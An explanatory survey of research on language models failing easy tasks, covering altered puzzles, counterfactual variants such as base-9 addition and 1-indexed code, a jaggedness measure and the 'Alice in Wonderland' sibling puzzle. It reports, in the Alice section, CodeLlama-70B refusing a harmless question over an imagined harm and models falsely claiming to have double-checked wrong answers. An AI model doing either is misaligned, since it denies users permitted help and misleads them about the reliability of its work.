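# Where language models fail on tasks that people find trivial, and what altered tasks reveal about why

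## What counts as failing a trivial task?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, among their recent achievements. In the same paper, models from several companies answer incorrectly when shown a picture of a neon sign and asked for the colour of the third letter of each word.

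Researchers mostly study failures on trivial tasks by slightly changing a familiar task and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should. This work depends on first establishing what makes a task trivial and what can be inferred from a right or wrong answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and it may have hundreds of billions of them. Before text reaches the network, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model therefore receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters, which is part of the reason models miscount letters.

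Training sets the parameters. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, illustrates the process with a sentence that breaks off after "a lower grade than he". The network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a separate program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After many repetitions over a vast collection of web pages, books and transcripts, the network assigns a high probability to "deserved" and a low one to "grapes". Developers then train the network further on conversations, instructions and people's ratings of competing answers, so that it behaves like an assistant.

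Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, which companies often call "thinking". In this mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so it can work through a long calculation in small pieces. This takes more time and computing power.

A model can answer the same question differently on different runs because the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software usually picks a token at random according to them. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, about three runs in ten will begin with "no". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but answers still varied with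 every model they tried. One known cause is that servers process many requests together, which can slightly change the order in which numbers are added, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

One screenshot of a wrong answer is good evidence that a model can fail but poor evidence of how often it does. A screenshot of a right answer is likewise poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, it gets four out of four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Reliability, in the strict sense of getting a task right on every attempt and in every close variant, is much harder than getting it right once.

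### Three senses of "trivial"

A task may be trivial because most people who try it get it right, because it takes few steps, or because somebody edited a harder question to remove the difficulty. Papers on the subject tend to switch between these meanings, although a task can be trivial in one sense but not another.

Counting how often a few given words occur in a long page takes many steps but no clever idea. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, built several tasks like this, which they describe as easy for people "albeit tedious". OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was almost perfect at counting up to six words in a paragraph, but its accuracy fell below 40% with three or more words to count in passages of at least 2,000 words. Small slips are enough to produce such a drop. A person or program that errs on average once in a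 thousand words gets through 2,000 words without a mistake only about one time in seven. Malek and colleagues call the task easy because each step stays simple however many there are, which doesn't mean that most people would get the right count.

A short question can also catch people out. In one of Williams and Huckle's items, someone walks to a friend's house at 3 mph and wants to know how fast to run back to double the average speed for the whole trip. No speed is fast enough, because a round trip at 6 mph would take exactly as long as the walk there already took. The tempting answer is 9 mph, since 3 and 9 average to 6. The correct argument fits in two lines, but it is not obvious that most adults would find it.

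Readers may not notice that a puzzle has been edited. In a well-known puzzle, four people must cross a bridge at night with one torch, at most two at a time, and they need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross. The best total is 17 minutes. Williams and Huckle's version leaves out the limit of two, so all four can walk together and cross in 10 minutes. This is a trivialised puzzle, a well-known puzzle edited by a few words so that its answer becomes obvious. The answer may not be obvious, though, to someone who half remembers the original and supplies the missing rule from memory.

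Published standards for "easy" also differ. Kelly and colleagues want tasks that a majority of people can complete. Salesforce, the software company, built a set of questions that it expects at least 10% of high-school students to solve, which is a low bar, though it says most of the questions are easier than that. Williams and Huckle used no formal definition and judged for themselves whether the average adult would find a question easy. The only one of these standards that an outsider can check is a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions.

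### Memorisation and contamination

Memorisation here means producing an answer because it, or text very like it, was in the training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in that data. The Yale Review's essay reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The later problems could have been harder, but the timing of the drop is strong evidence of contamination.

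A model can answer a familiar question correctly by recall or by reasoning, and the answer alone doesn't show which it used. In the standard Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three. A model that answers "switch" may have worked through the cases or may be repeating one of the many explanations online. Williams and Huckle changed the puzzle so that the host opens no door and only offers a different one. All three doors are then equally likely to hide the prize, so switching gains nothing. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, identified this as the Monty Hall problem and answered that switching is always better. This wrong answer is informative because it most plausibly came from the solution to the standard puzzle.

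Not every answer is clearly a pass or a failure. A good example is a puzzle from Malek and colleagues about chameleons of three colours. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to decide whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting changes the difference between any two of the counts by either 0 or 3, so the remainders of those differences on division by 3 never change. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach zero together, which requires a difference divisible by 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

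The trivialised version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Purple and yellow are now equal in number, so they can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it never mentioned pairing them off. It applied the original puzzle's remainder argument to the new numbers, found no contradiction, and concluded that the outcome was possible. That conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because a remainder argument can rule an outcome out but can't on its own show that a sequence of meetings leads to it.

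There were other cases like this. Malek and colleagues had people read eight models' answers to 97 trivialised puzzles and mark any material that belonged to the original puzzle but not the new one. For each model, between 2 and 13 of the 97 answers were correct but contained such material, which a marker who looked only at the final answer would miss.

### The early examples

Most of the famous cases are now historical, dating from 2024 or a little earlier. Models counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, posted that a leading model had picked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. His post, *Jagged Intelligence*, also reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, found two r's in "barrier", which has three. Another popular test was the old puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, altered so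 that everything fits in the boat at once, but models still ferried the goat back and forth. Questions about whether to walk or drive to a car wash came later.

Williams and Huckle made one of the first systematic collections of trivial tasks that language models often fail. They wrote thirty questions, put them to seven models in April 2024 and marked the answers by hand, without knowing which model had produced which. A correct answer earned full marks with sound reasoning and 60% with faulty reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 38%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 35%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored lowest at 16%. Fourteen people who answered the questions in an online quiz averaged 86%. On GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 92%.

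When asked for the best way to find the fastest of six horses, GPT-4 Turbo gave a plan with heats and play-offs, although all six could have raced together. The question resembles a well-known puzzle with 25 horses and a track that holds five. In the river-crossing puzzle, the boat had three secure compartments, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's answer was that the wolf could stay with the goat because the cabbage was "no longer a threat".

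The 38% score doesn't measure how well models do on easy questions in general, because a question entered the collection only if at least one of the models got it wrong. With only thirty questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo is also wide, from 23% to 55%. Some of the questions are not clearly easy, either. Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many are subjective, and that plenty of people would fail when asked for a sentence with no word that appears in the Bible. The gap between models and people is too wide for these problems to explain away, but they make its exact size unreliable.

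A follow-up test suggests that the models failed partly because they misread the questions. Williams and Huckle had each model ask clarifying questions, answered them, and then asked the original question again. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 52%. Across all the models, 71 answers improved, 16 got worse and 128 stayed the same. But an answer to a clarifying question can reveal the point the model had missed, so this is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it seems.

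By August 2025, Malek and colleagues were writing about the "strawberry" failure in the past tense. In May of that year, UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* reported that most models without a reasoning mode still struggled with many of the thirty questions, though it gave no scores. Models with a reasoning mode could also fail altered puzzles. Salesforce gave two leading reasoning models a river crossing in which the boat holds the man and all three of his belongings, and both gave the usual solution with its many trips. By the middle of 2026, test makers had to look harder for failures. Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts and kept only those that at least one of five current models got wrong at least once in four tries. A high score on the 2024 questions would be hard to interpret today because they have been online for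 more than two years, and Williams and Huckle thought it plausible that a developer might one day train a model on them.

### "Jagged" ability

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about AI in professional work, introduced the term to describe how AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about equally difficult. The journal *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). In July 2024, Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to stress a starker contrast, between complex mathematics and "very dumb problems". Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, pointed out the earlier use within minutes, and Karpathy replied that he might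 have come across the term before (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026).

In 1988, well before today's language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that basic perception took computers much more computation than high-level reasoning, roughly the reverse of what people would expect.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of jaggedness. For each task, it subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the standard deviation of the human scores. It caps extreme values of the result, z, for instance at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks, so a model scores 0 if it is above or below the human average by the same margin on every task.

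The worked example uses two tests. On a 2025 mathematics contest for strong school students, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a z of 1.99. On a set of visual pattern puzzles it had −1.02, which gives an index of 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91, mostly because the puzzle score rose. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and the figures are meant only as an illustration. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, and the model would look even more jagged against ordinary adults.

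Morris and colleagues point out that people's abilities are uneven too. They call jaggedness anthropocentric because a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. Their index also uses one average score per task, so it doesn't show when a model solves a puzzle but fails a version that differs by a single word. Detecting that difference requires comparing the answers pair by pair.

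## How does changing a rule separate recall from reasoning?

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison for eleven tasks. They started with default tasks, which are in the usual form that appears often in training data. They then wrote counterfactual variants, which change a rule, convention or fact so that the usual answer no longer holds. For example, adding in base 9 is a counterfactual variant of adding in base 10. The paper was published in 2024, but its results are for models from early 2023.

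Newly written questions solve only part of the contamination problem. A sum such as 4,817 + 2,965 may not appear in the training data, but a model that gets it right may still have learned a method that works only in base 10. Giving the model sums in another base tests whether its method is limited in this way.

### Tasks as functions

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function, f_w: X → Y, which maps an input x to an output y under a set of assumed conditions w. For addition, x is a pair of numbers, y is their sum, and w includes the number base. The default conditions are the ones that hold for most examples of the task in text. A variant changes these conditions but keeps the general procedure, so the same input leads to a different output.

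The model's answer, h(f, w, x), is the one with the highest probability given a prompt that states both the task and the conditions:

h(f, w, x) = the y′ that maximises P(y′ | description of f and x, description of w)

The score under conditions w is the share of test inputs for which the model's answer, h(f, w, x), equals the correct answer, f_w(x). A model with a general procedure for the task should score about as well on the variant as on the default. If its procedure works only under the default conditions, its score should drop. The inference is also valid only if the two versions are about equally hard, since a harder variant would lower any solver's score.

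Take 27 + 62. In base 10 the answer is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, so "10" means nine and "100" means eighty-one. The calculation goes as follows:

- In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, which base 9 writes as 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is again nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
- The carried 1 goes in a new column, and the answer is 100.

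Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81. Someone who understands carrying just has to carry at 9 instead of 10, but someone who has only memorized base-10 sums will say 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9. An answer of 90 suggests that someone tried to use the new rule but slipped.

The researchers deliberately chose mild changes. Programmers use base 8 and base 16, guitarists retune their strings, and some programming languages count from 1. The training data probably included text about most of these variants, though much less than about the standard versions. This makes the test easier to pass, so the gap could be larger than the researchers measured when conditions are truly new to the model.

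### The eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. They ran most tasks both with and without the added sentence "Let's think step by step", which prompts a model to write out its working. The table gives GPT-4's scores with that sentence, except for writing programs, which they tested only without it. The last column gives GPT-4's score on an easier question about the changed rule. Ranges show scores across several variants of the same task.

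| Task | Default → variant | Default score (%) | Variant score (%) | Check on changed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 → base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90–100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Positions count from 0 → from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Positions count from 0 → from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same check as above |
| Finding the main subject and verb | English word order → five other orders | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
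| Logical deduction | Premises fit common sense → contradict it | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects in a room | Usual compass directions → swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98 | 9–71 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright → upside down or rotated | 86 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Fingering chords | Standard tuning → one or two strings retuned | 42.5 (guitar), 20.4 (ukulele) | 10.0–25.8 (guitar), 2.8–16.7 (ukulele) | 100 |
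| Naming the nth note of a tune | C major → other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual start → knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Usual rule → changed rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61 | 96 |

The drop is under ten points for some word orders but close to ninety for one rotation of the compass.

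**Arithmetic.** For each base, the researchers drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers. For bases other than 10, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so adding as usual would always be wrong. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 98.2% in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9. The other models' scores fell further, from 99.0% to 9.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 98.7% to 0.9% for Claude.

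The filter makes the variants slightly harder, because every base-9 sum that passes it needs a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need none. GPT-4 made so few mistakes in base 10 that this can explain very little of the gap. Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 also scored far lower in base 9 (23.4%) than in base 8 (82.3%). Adding in base 9 seems unlikely to be that much harder in itself, but base 8 is more common in text about computing.

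The programming language Python numbers the positions in a list or string from 0, so position 4 of "qrstu" holds the letter u. Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, which is identical except that it numbers positions from 1, so position 4 holds t. They gave GPT-4 programs and asked what each would print. On 113 test cases where the two languages give different outputs, its accuracy was 73.5% for Python and 24.8% for ThonPy.

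The result was similar when GPT-4 wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. On the 53 exercises where the standard solution fails in ThonPy, GPT-4's first attempt was correct 82.5% of the time in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. On all 164, the drop was smaller, from 87.4% to 68.2%, because many programs work the same wherever counting starts. Writing ThonPy requires more than shifting every position by one, because the labels used to look up items in Python's dictionaries don't change. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so memorised solutions may have raised the Python scores.

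In a chess variant that swaps the starting squares of the knights and bishops, the model has to say whether a four-move opening, with two moves by each side, is legal. White can start an ordinary game by moving a knight to f3, but in the variant no knight can reach that square in one move. The knight that now starts on f1 can go to e3 instead. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% on ordinary chess to 53.6% on the variant, where guessing would give 50%.

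After this drop, GPT-4's score fits guessing, or a mixture of the two sets of rules, better than it fits simple recitation of ordinary chess. Half of the 400 openings were legal only from the ordinary starting position and half only from the swapped one, so a model that kept applying ordinary chess would get almost all of them wrong. Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored exactly 50.0%, which is also what a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

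### Did the models understand the changed rule?

A model might fail a variant because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simpler question that depends on the same rule. For number bases, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, so an answer of 19 means the model is still counting in base 10. The check used 200 numbers per base, half ending in the base's highest digit, where adding one requires a carry, and half ending in 0.

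GPT-4 scored 90% on the check in base 9, so it was not mostly overlooking the instruction. Carrying errors alone are also unlikely to explain its 38.6% score on addition. If a sum took two carrying steps and each independently succeeded 90% of the time, 81% of the answers would be right.

The weaker models often failed the check. GPT-3.5 scored 25.9% on the check for ThonPy, compared with 94.1% on the same questions about ordinary Python. Its score of 10.6% for predicting what ThonPy programs print is therefore weak evidence about whether it could follow a program under a rule it had understood. The gap between the two check scores is still evidence that it depended on the default, because the questions were only about simple things, such as which letter is in position 4.

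Passing the check doesn't prove that a model can apply the rule throughout a task. For many tasks the researchers put the check in a separate prompt, so a model could apply the rule in a short answer but stop applying it during a longer calculation. In the compass task the check was part of the same answer, but the prompt had already listed the new directions and the model only had to repeat them, so GPT-4 could have got its perfect score by copying. When the compass was turned by 180 degrees, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, compared with about 17% for random placement. A score below chance suggests a consistent error, such as using the ordinary compass, which would put every object on the opposite side.

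The check also doesn't show that the two versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. With melodies, a musician may recall the tune in its familiar key and then shift the note, which takes two steps instead of one. The researchers didn't test people, so it is still unclear whether the changed rules are harder for people too.

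### What the drops leave standing

The paper's results suggest that the models did some reasoning and some reciting. Scores stayed above chance on most variants. In the altered card game, picking one of the ten remaining cards at random would give 10%, but GPT-4 got 61%, which pure recall of the original game would not produce.

Models that did better on a default task usually did better on its variants too, and the chords that GPT-4 fingered well in standard tuning were also easier for it in altered tunings. This pattern would be odd if performance on the variants had nothing to do with performance on the default. In the compass task, however, GPT-4 with the step-by-step prompt had the best default score but lost the most on the variants, and PaLM 2 scored higher with the compass turned by 180 degrees (91%) than on the default (84%).

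Models did better on more familiar variants. Their accuracy was usually higher in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on drop D, a common tuning that lowers a single string. On the others, its accuracy generally fell as the tunings differed more from the standard one. In a related analysis of 1,204 logic problems, models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, which shouldn't matter to a deduction.

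Worked examples helped a lot. Wu and colleagues put up to sixteen solved sums in the prompt, each showing how to add the columns and carry. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums changed as follows:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Base 8 (%) | Base 9 (%) | Base 10 (%) | Base 11 (%) | Base 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
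| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

In base 8, one example closed nearly the whole gap. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned octal addition from a single sum, so the 60.2% without examples probably understates what it could already do. In the other three bases, a gap of more than ten points remained after sixteen examples, and the gains were levelling off. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

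GPT-4's results on longer sums are better explained by a well-practised way of adding that was tied to base 10 than by recall of the answers. When the sums went from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues see the slow decline in base 10 as an effect of memorisation, because longer sums are no harder for someone who has memorised the answers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and it is implausible that the training data contained most of their sums. A method tied to base 10 would be a real calculation, and it would still fail when the base changed. A drop in score after a rule change therefore shows that a skill is specific to the default rule, which is a weaker claim than that the model recited its answers.

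Wu and colleagues conclude only that the models' ability rests "at least in part" on behaviour that doesn't transfer. Later writers have sometimes gone further. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes the experiment to show that models can't generalise their knowledge to a new task setting. Two results count against such an absolute claim: the models improved when given a few worked examples, and many of their scores on the variants were well above chance.

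### Changed rules and newer models

All these figures are for models more than three years old, which came before reasoning modes. No one seems to have rerun the full set of eleven tasks on the leading models of 2026. Several newer studies partly overlap with this work, but mostly use smaller models.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When a question stated a rule that contradicts common knowledge, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge", but "consistently" is too strong, because both models still answered more than a third of these questions correctly.

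Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures on number bases in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, a paper mainly about when it helps to keep part of a failed solution and retry the rest. They tested eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

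The comparison mixes two differences, since multiplication is harder than addition in any base. Base 7 also needs its own times table, which few people or programs have had reason to learn. The results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest model was right 8% of the time on its first attempt but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. A steady 8% chance on each of 32 independent attempts would give about 93%, so repetition alone could account for most of the increase. The model could evidently reach the right answer under the changed rule, but it was far from reliable. It never got a base-7 multiplication right with seven or more digits.

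### Where in the reasoning does the error occur?

A low score on a variant doesn't show which step went wrong. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into four stages and tests them separately on eleven sets of questions. The sets include the number-base sums of Wu and colleagues and a task about code that counts from 1.

The stages come from the theory of causal models. Suppose a student from a low-income family has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with a tutor? Tutoring is the exposure, X, the thing that the question changes. Family income is a covariate, Z, which stays fixed. Study time is a mediator, M, through which tutoring affects the outcome, Y, the exam score. To answer, one first works out the new study time from the new exposure, and then the new score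 from both:

Y′ = f_Y(x′, M′, z), where M′ = f_M(x′, z)

In the paper's example, tutoring raises study time to nine hours and the score to 85. For a sum in base 8, the exposure is the number base, the covariates are the two numbers being added, the mediator is the intermediate calculation, and the outcome is the total.

A model must (1) identify these variables, (2) say which affects which, (3) spot what the question has changed, and (4) work out the new mediator and outcome. At each stage, Yang and colleagues supplied the correct results from earlier stages so that mistakes could not carry over. They scored most stages by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that rises when a model lists the right items and falls when it lists extra ones.

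Models were good at saying which variable affects which, mostly scoring above 90, and generally good at spotting the change. They scored lower when they had to work out its consequences. GPT-5 scored 82.7 for the final outcome of the number-base problems and 71.5 for the code problems. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta, scored 52.4 and 41.2. This matches the 2023 results, in which GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but then failed to apply it correctly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the outcome scores by 2 to 5 points on the six sets of questions where the researchers tried it.

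The scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5 scored 85.6 at identifying the outcome of the unchanged sums, although GPT-4 could already add two-digit numbers in base 10 almost perfectly in 2023. Something other than bad arithmetic must therefore be lowering the score. One likely cause is that the list of accepted answers is too narrow. For a sum in base 8, the expected intermediate step is to convert to base 10 and back, but adding directly in base 8 is just as valid. In another example, a runner collapses during a marathon and the expected mediator is dehydration, so "overexertion" counts as an error.

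The researchers also capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off answers from models that reason at length. The study is more reliable for comparing the difficulty of the stages than for estimating how often GPT-5 would get a base-8 sum wrong.

### Games with new payoffs

Changing a rule can also change the best strategy. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with repeated rounds of two standard games, rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

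The study changed the labels of the moves, the payoffs, or both. Renaming "rock" alone should not affect how a good player plays, but changing the payoffs may require a new strategy. Suppose, for example, that a win with rock earns two points from the opponent and any other win earns one. A careful player would then choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, instead of playing each move a third of the time, because rock has become more attractive and paper beats it. A model that still plays each move equally often is relying on the strategy for the ordinary game.

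Many models looked competent in the familiar games but kept using stock strategies after the payoffs changed, as one would expect if they were following a habit tied to the default version. Their play is harder to score than arithmetic, though, because the best strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how the other player behaves. The same moves can be a mistake against one opponent and sensible against another.

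### Four kinds of altered task

The prompts for the number-base sums state the new rule. Other altered tasks make a change without stating it, or change only details that shouldn't affect the method. The table compares the main kinds. For the last kind, the hidden constraint is an unstated fact that determines the right answer, and a minimal pair is two prompts that differ by one small edit that reverses the right answer.

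| Kind of change | Example | What a drop in score can show | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rule | Add in base 9 instead of base 10 | The method works best, or only, under the usual rule | The new rule may be harder in itself |
| Changed names and numbers | Give a school word problem new people and quantities | Success depended partly on the original wording or values | New numbers can make the calculation harder |
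| Puzzle made trivial | Let everything fit in the boat in a river-crossing puzzle | The famous solution overrides what the question says | A reader may take the edit for a mistake and answer the original |
| Minimal pair with a hidden constraint | Ask whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, once to wash the car and once to meet a friend there | The model misses the unstated fact that the car has to be there to be washed | A general preference for one answer gets one of the two prompts right without any reasoning |

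## Do answers change when only names and numbers change?

Researchers take an easy question, replace its names and numbers with blanks, and fill the blanks in many ways. Every version requires the same reasoning, so anyone who understands the problem should do about equally well on all of them. This makes a lower score easier to interpret than a lower score on sums in base 9, which may be harder than similar sums in base 10.

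The spread of scores matters as much as the average. Suppose one model always solves half the versions of a problem and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on each version. Both average 50%, but the first is affected by names or numbers that should make no difference.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built their test around a puzzle that they had released in May 2024 and named "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself. The number of brothers is irrelevant. The main test used four versions:

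- 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer: 7)
- 2 sisters and 4 brothers (answer: 3)
- 4 sisters and 1 brother (answer: 5)
- 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer: 2)

The researchers tested each of the main models on each version at least 30 times per prompt. One prompt asked for a solution, another asked the model to think carefully and double-check, and a third allowed only the final answer. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 was almost always wrong about the family with 4 sisters and 1 brother, but almost always right about the one with 4 brothers and 1 sister. The pattern was similar with all three prompts.

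Chance can't explain a swing this large. GPT-4 attempted each version 60 times, so the standard error of each score is at most about 6.5 percentage points. The numbers may not be the only cause, because the versions also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first, but neither difference affects the answer.

Averaged over the four versions and the two prompts that allowed an explanation, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and many were close to zero. When Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, the most common wrong answer was 4, which leaves out Alice herself. Even the better models gave that answer more often than the right one, so asking many times and taking the most common answer would not have helped.

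Perhaps the models had trouble reading the sentence, understanding families or adding. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What a model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (original) | M + 1 | Count Alice among her brother's sisters |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | See that sisters share the same brothers |
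| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Add the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Recognise that Alice is a girl and add one |

Nezhurina and colleagues also chose the numbers so that the correct answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. Models that had scored near zero on the original mostly did well on all three control questions, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control, because it needs the same calculation as the original. None of the controls tests whether a model counts Alice as one of her brother's sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure from one version to the next. The results also fit a narrower description, in which the models could count Alice among the sisters but whether they did so depended on irrelevant details.

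### Confident explanations of wrong answers

Many wrong answers came with a persuasive explanation. Claude 3 Opus correctly noted that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, then concluded that he must have as many sisters as she does. It added, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic." The prompt included an instruction to double-check, so the model may have just been repeating it.

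Command R+, a model from Cohere, gave each brother one sister instead of two and called this the "definitive answer". CodeLlama-70B, a programming model from Meta, refused to answer on the grounds that it might harm a person with Down syndrome, although the question mentioned no such person. When the researchers asked models how sure they were, most expressed high confidence in wrong answers, so a fluent, confident explanation did not mean the answer was right.

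### Contamination and early reasoning models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the puzzle, solved nearly every version. It did much worse on a closely related puzzle that was not yet public. In that puzzle, Alice has 3 sisters and her brother Bob has 6 brothers. The task is to work out how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is 7 (Bob and his 6 brothers).

Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data. To test whether a leak could produce the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original. Its score rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the new puzzle with Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that it does. The new puzzle may also be a little harder, because it describes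 the family from two people's points of view.

The researchers tested models with a reasoning mode on a puzzle about friends instead of the other two. Alice has some male and some female friends, all of whom are friends with one another, and the question is how many female friends one of her male friends has. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, averaged 59%, and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 53%. Both did much better than models without a reasoning mode, but their scores still varied widely with the numbers in the puzzle. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning got 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 0.3% on the friends puzzle.

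Two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, were more consistent until the researchers made the puzzle harder. In the new version, Alice has 3 male and M female colleagues, Bob has a separate circle of colleagues, and a woman called Matilda belongs to both circles. The task is to work out how many female colleagues Matilda has. She has Alice, the M − 1 other women around Alice, and one woman from Bob's circle, so the answer is again M + 1. When only M changed, o3-mini's success rate ranged from above 90% to below 10%. This is strong evidence of unreliability, but most people would no longer answer the puzzle at once.

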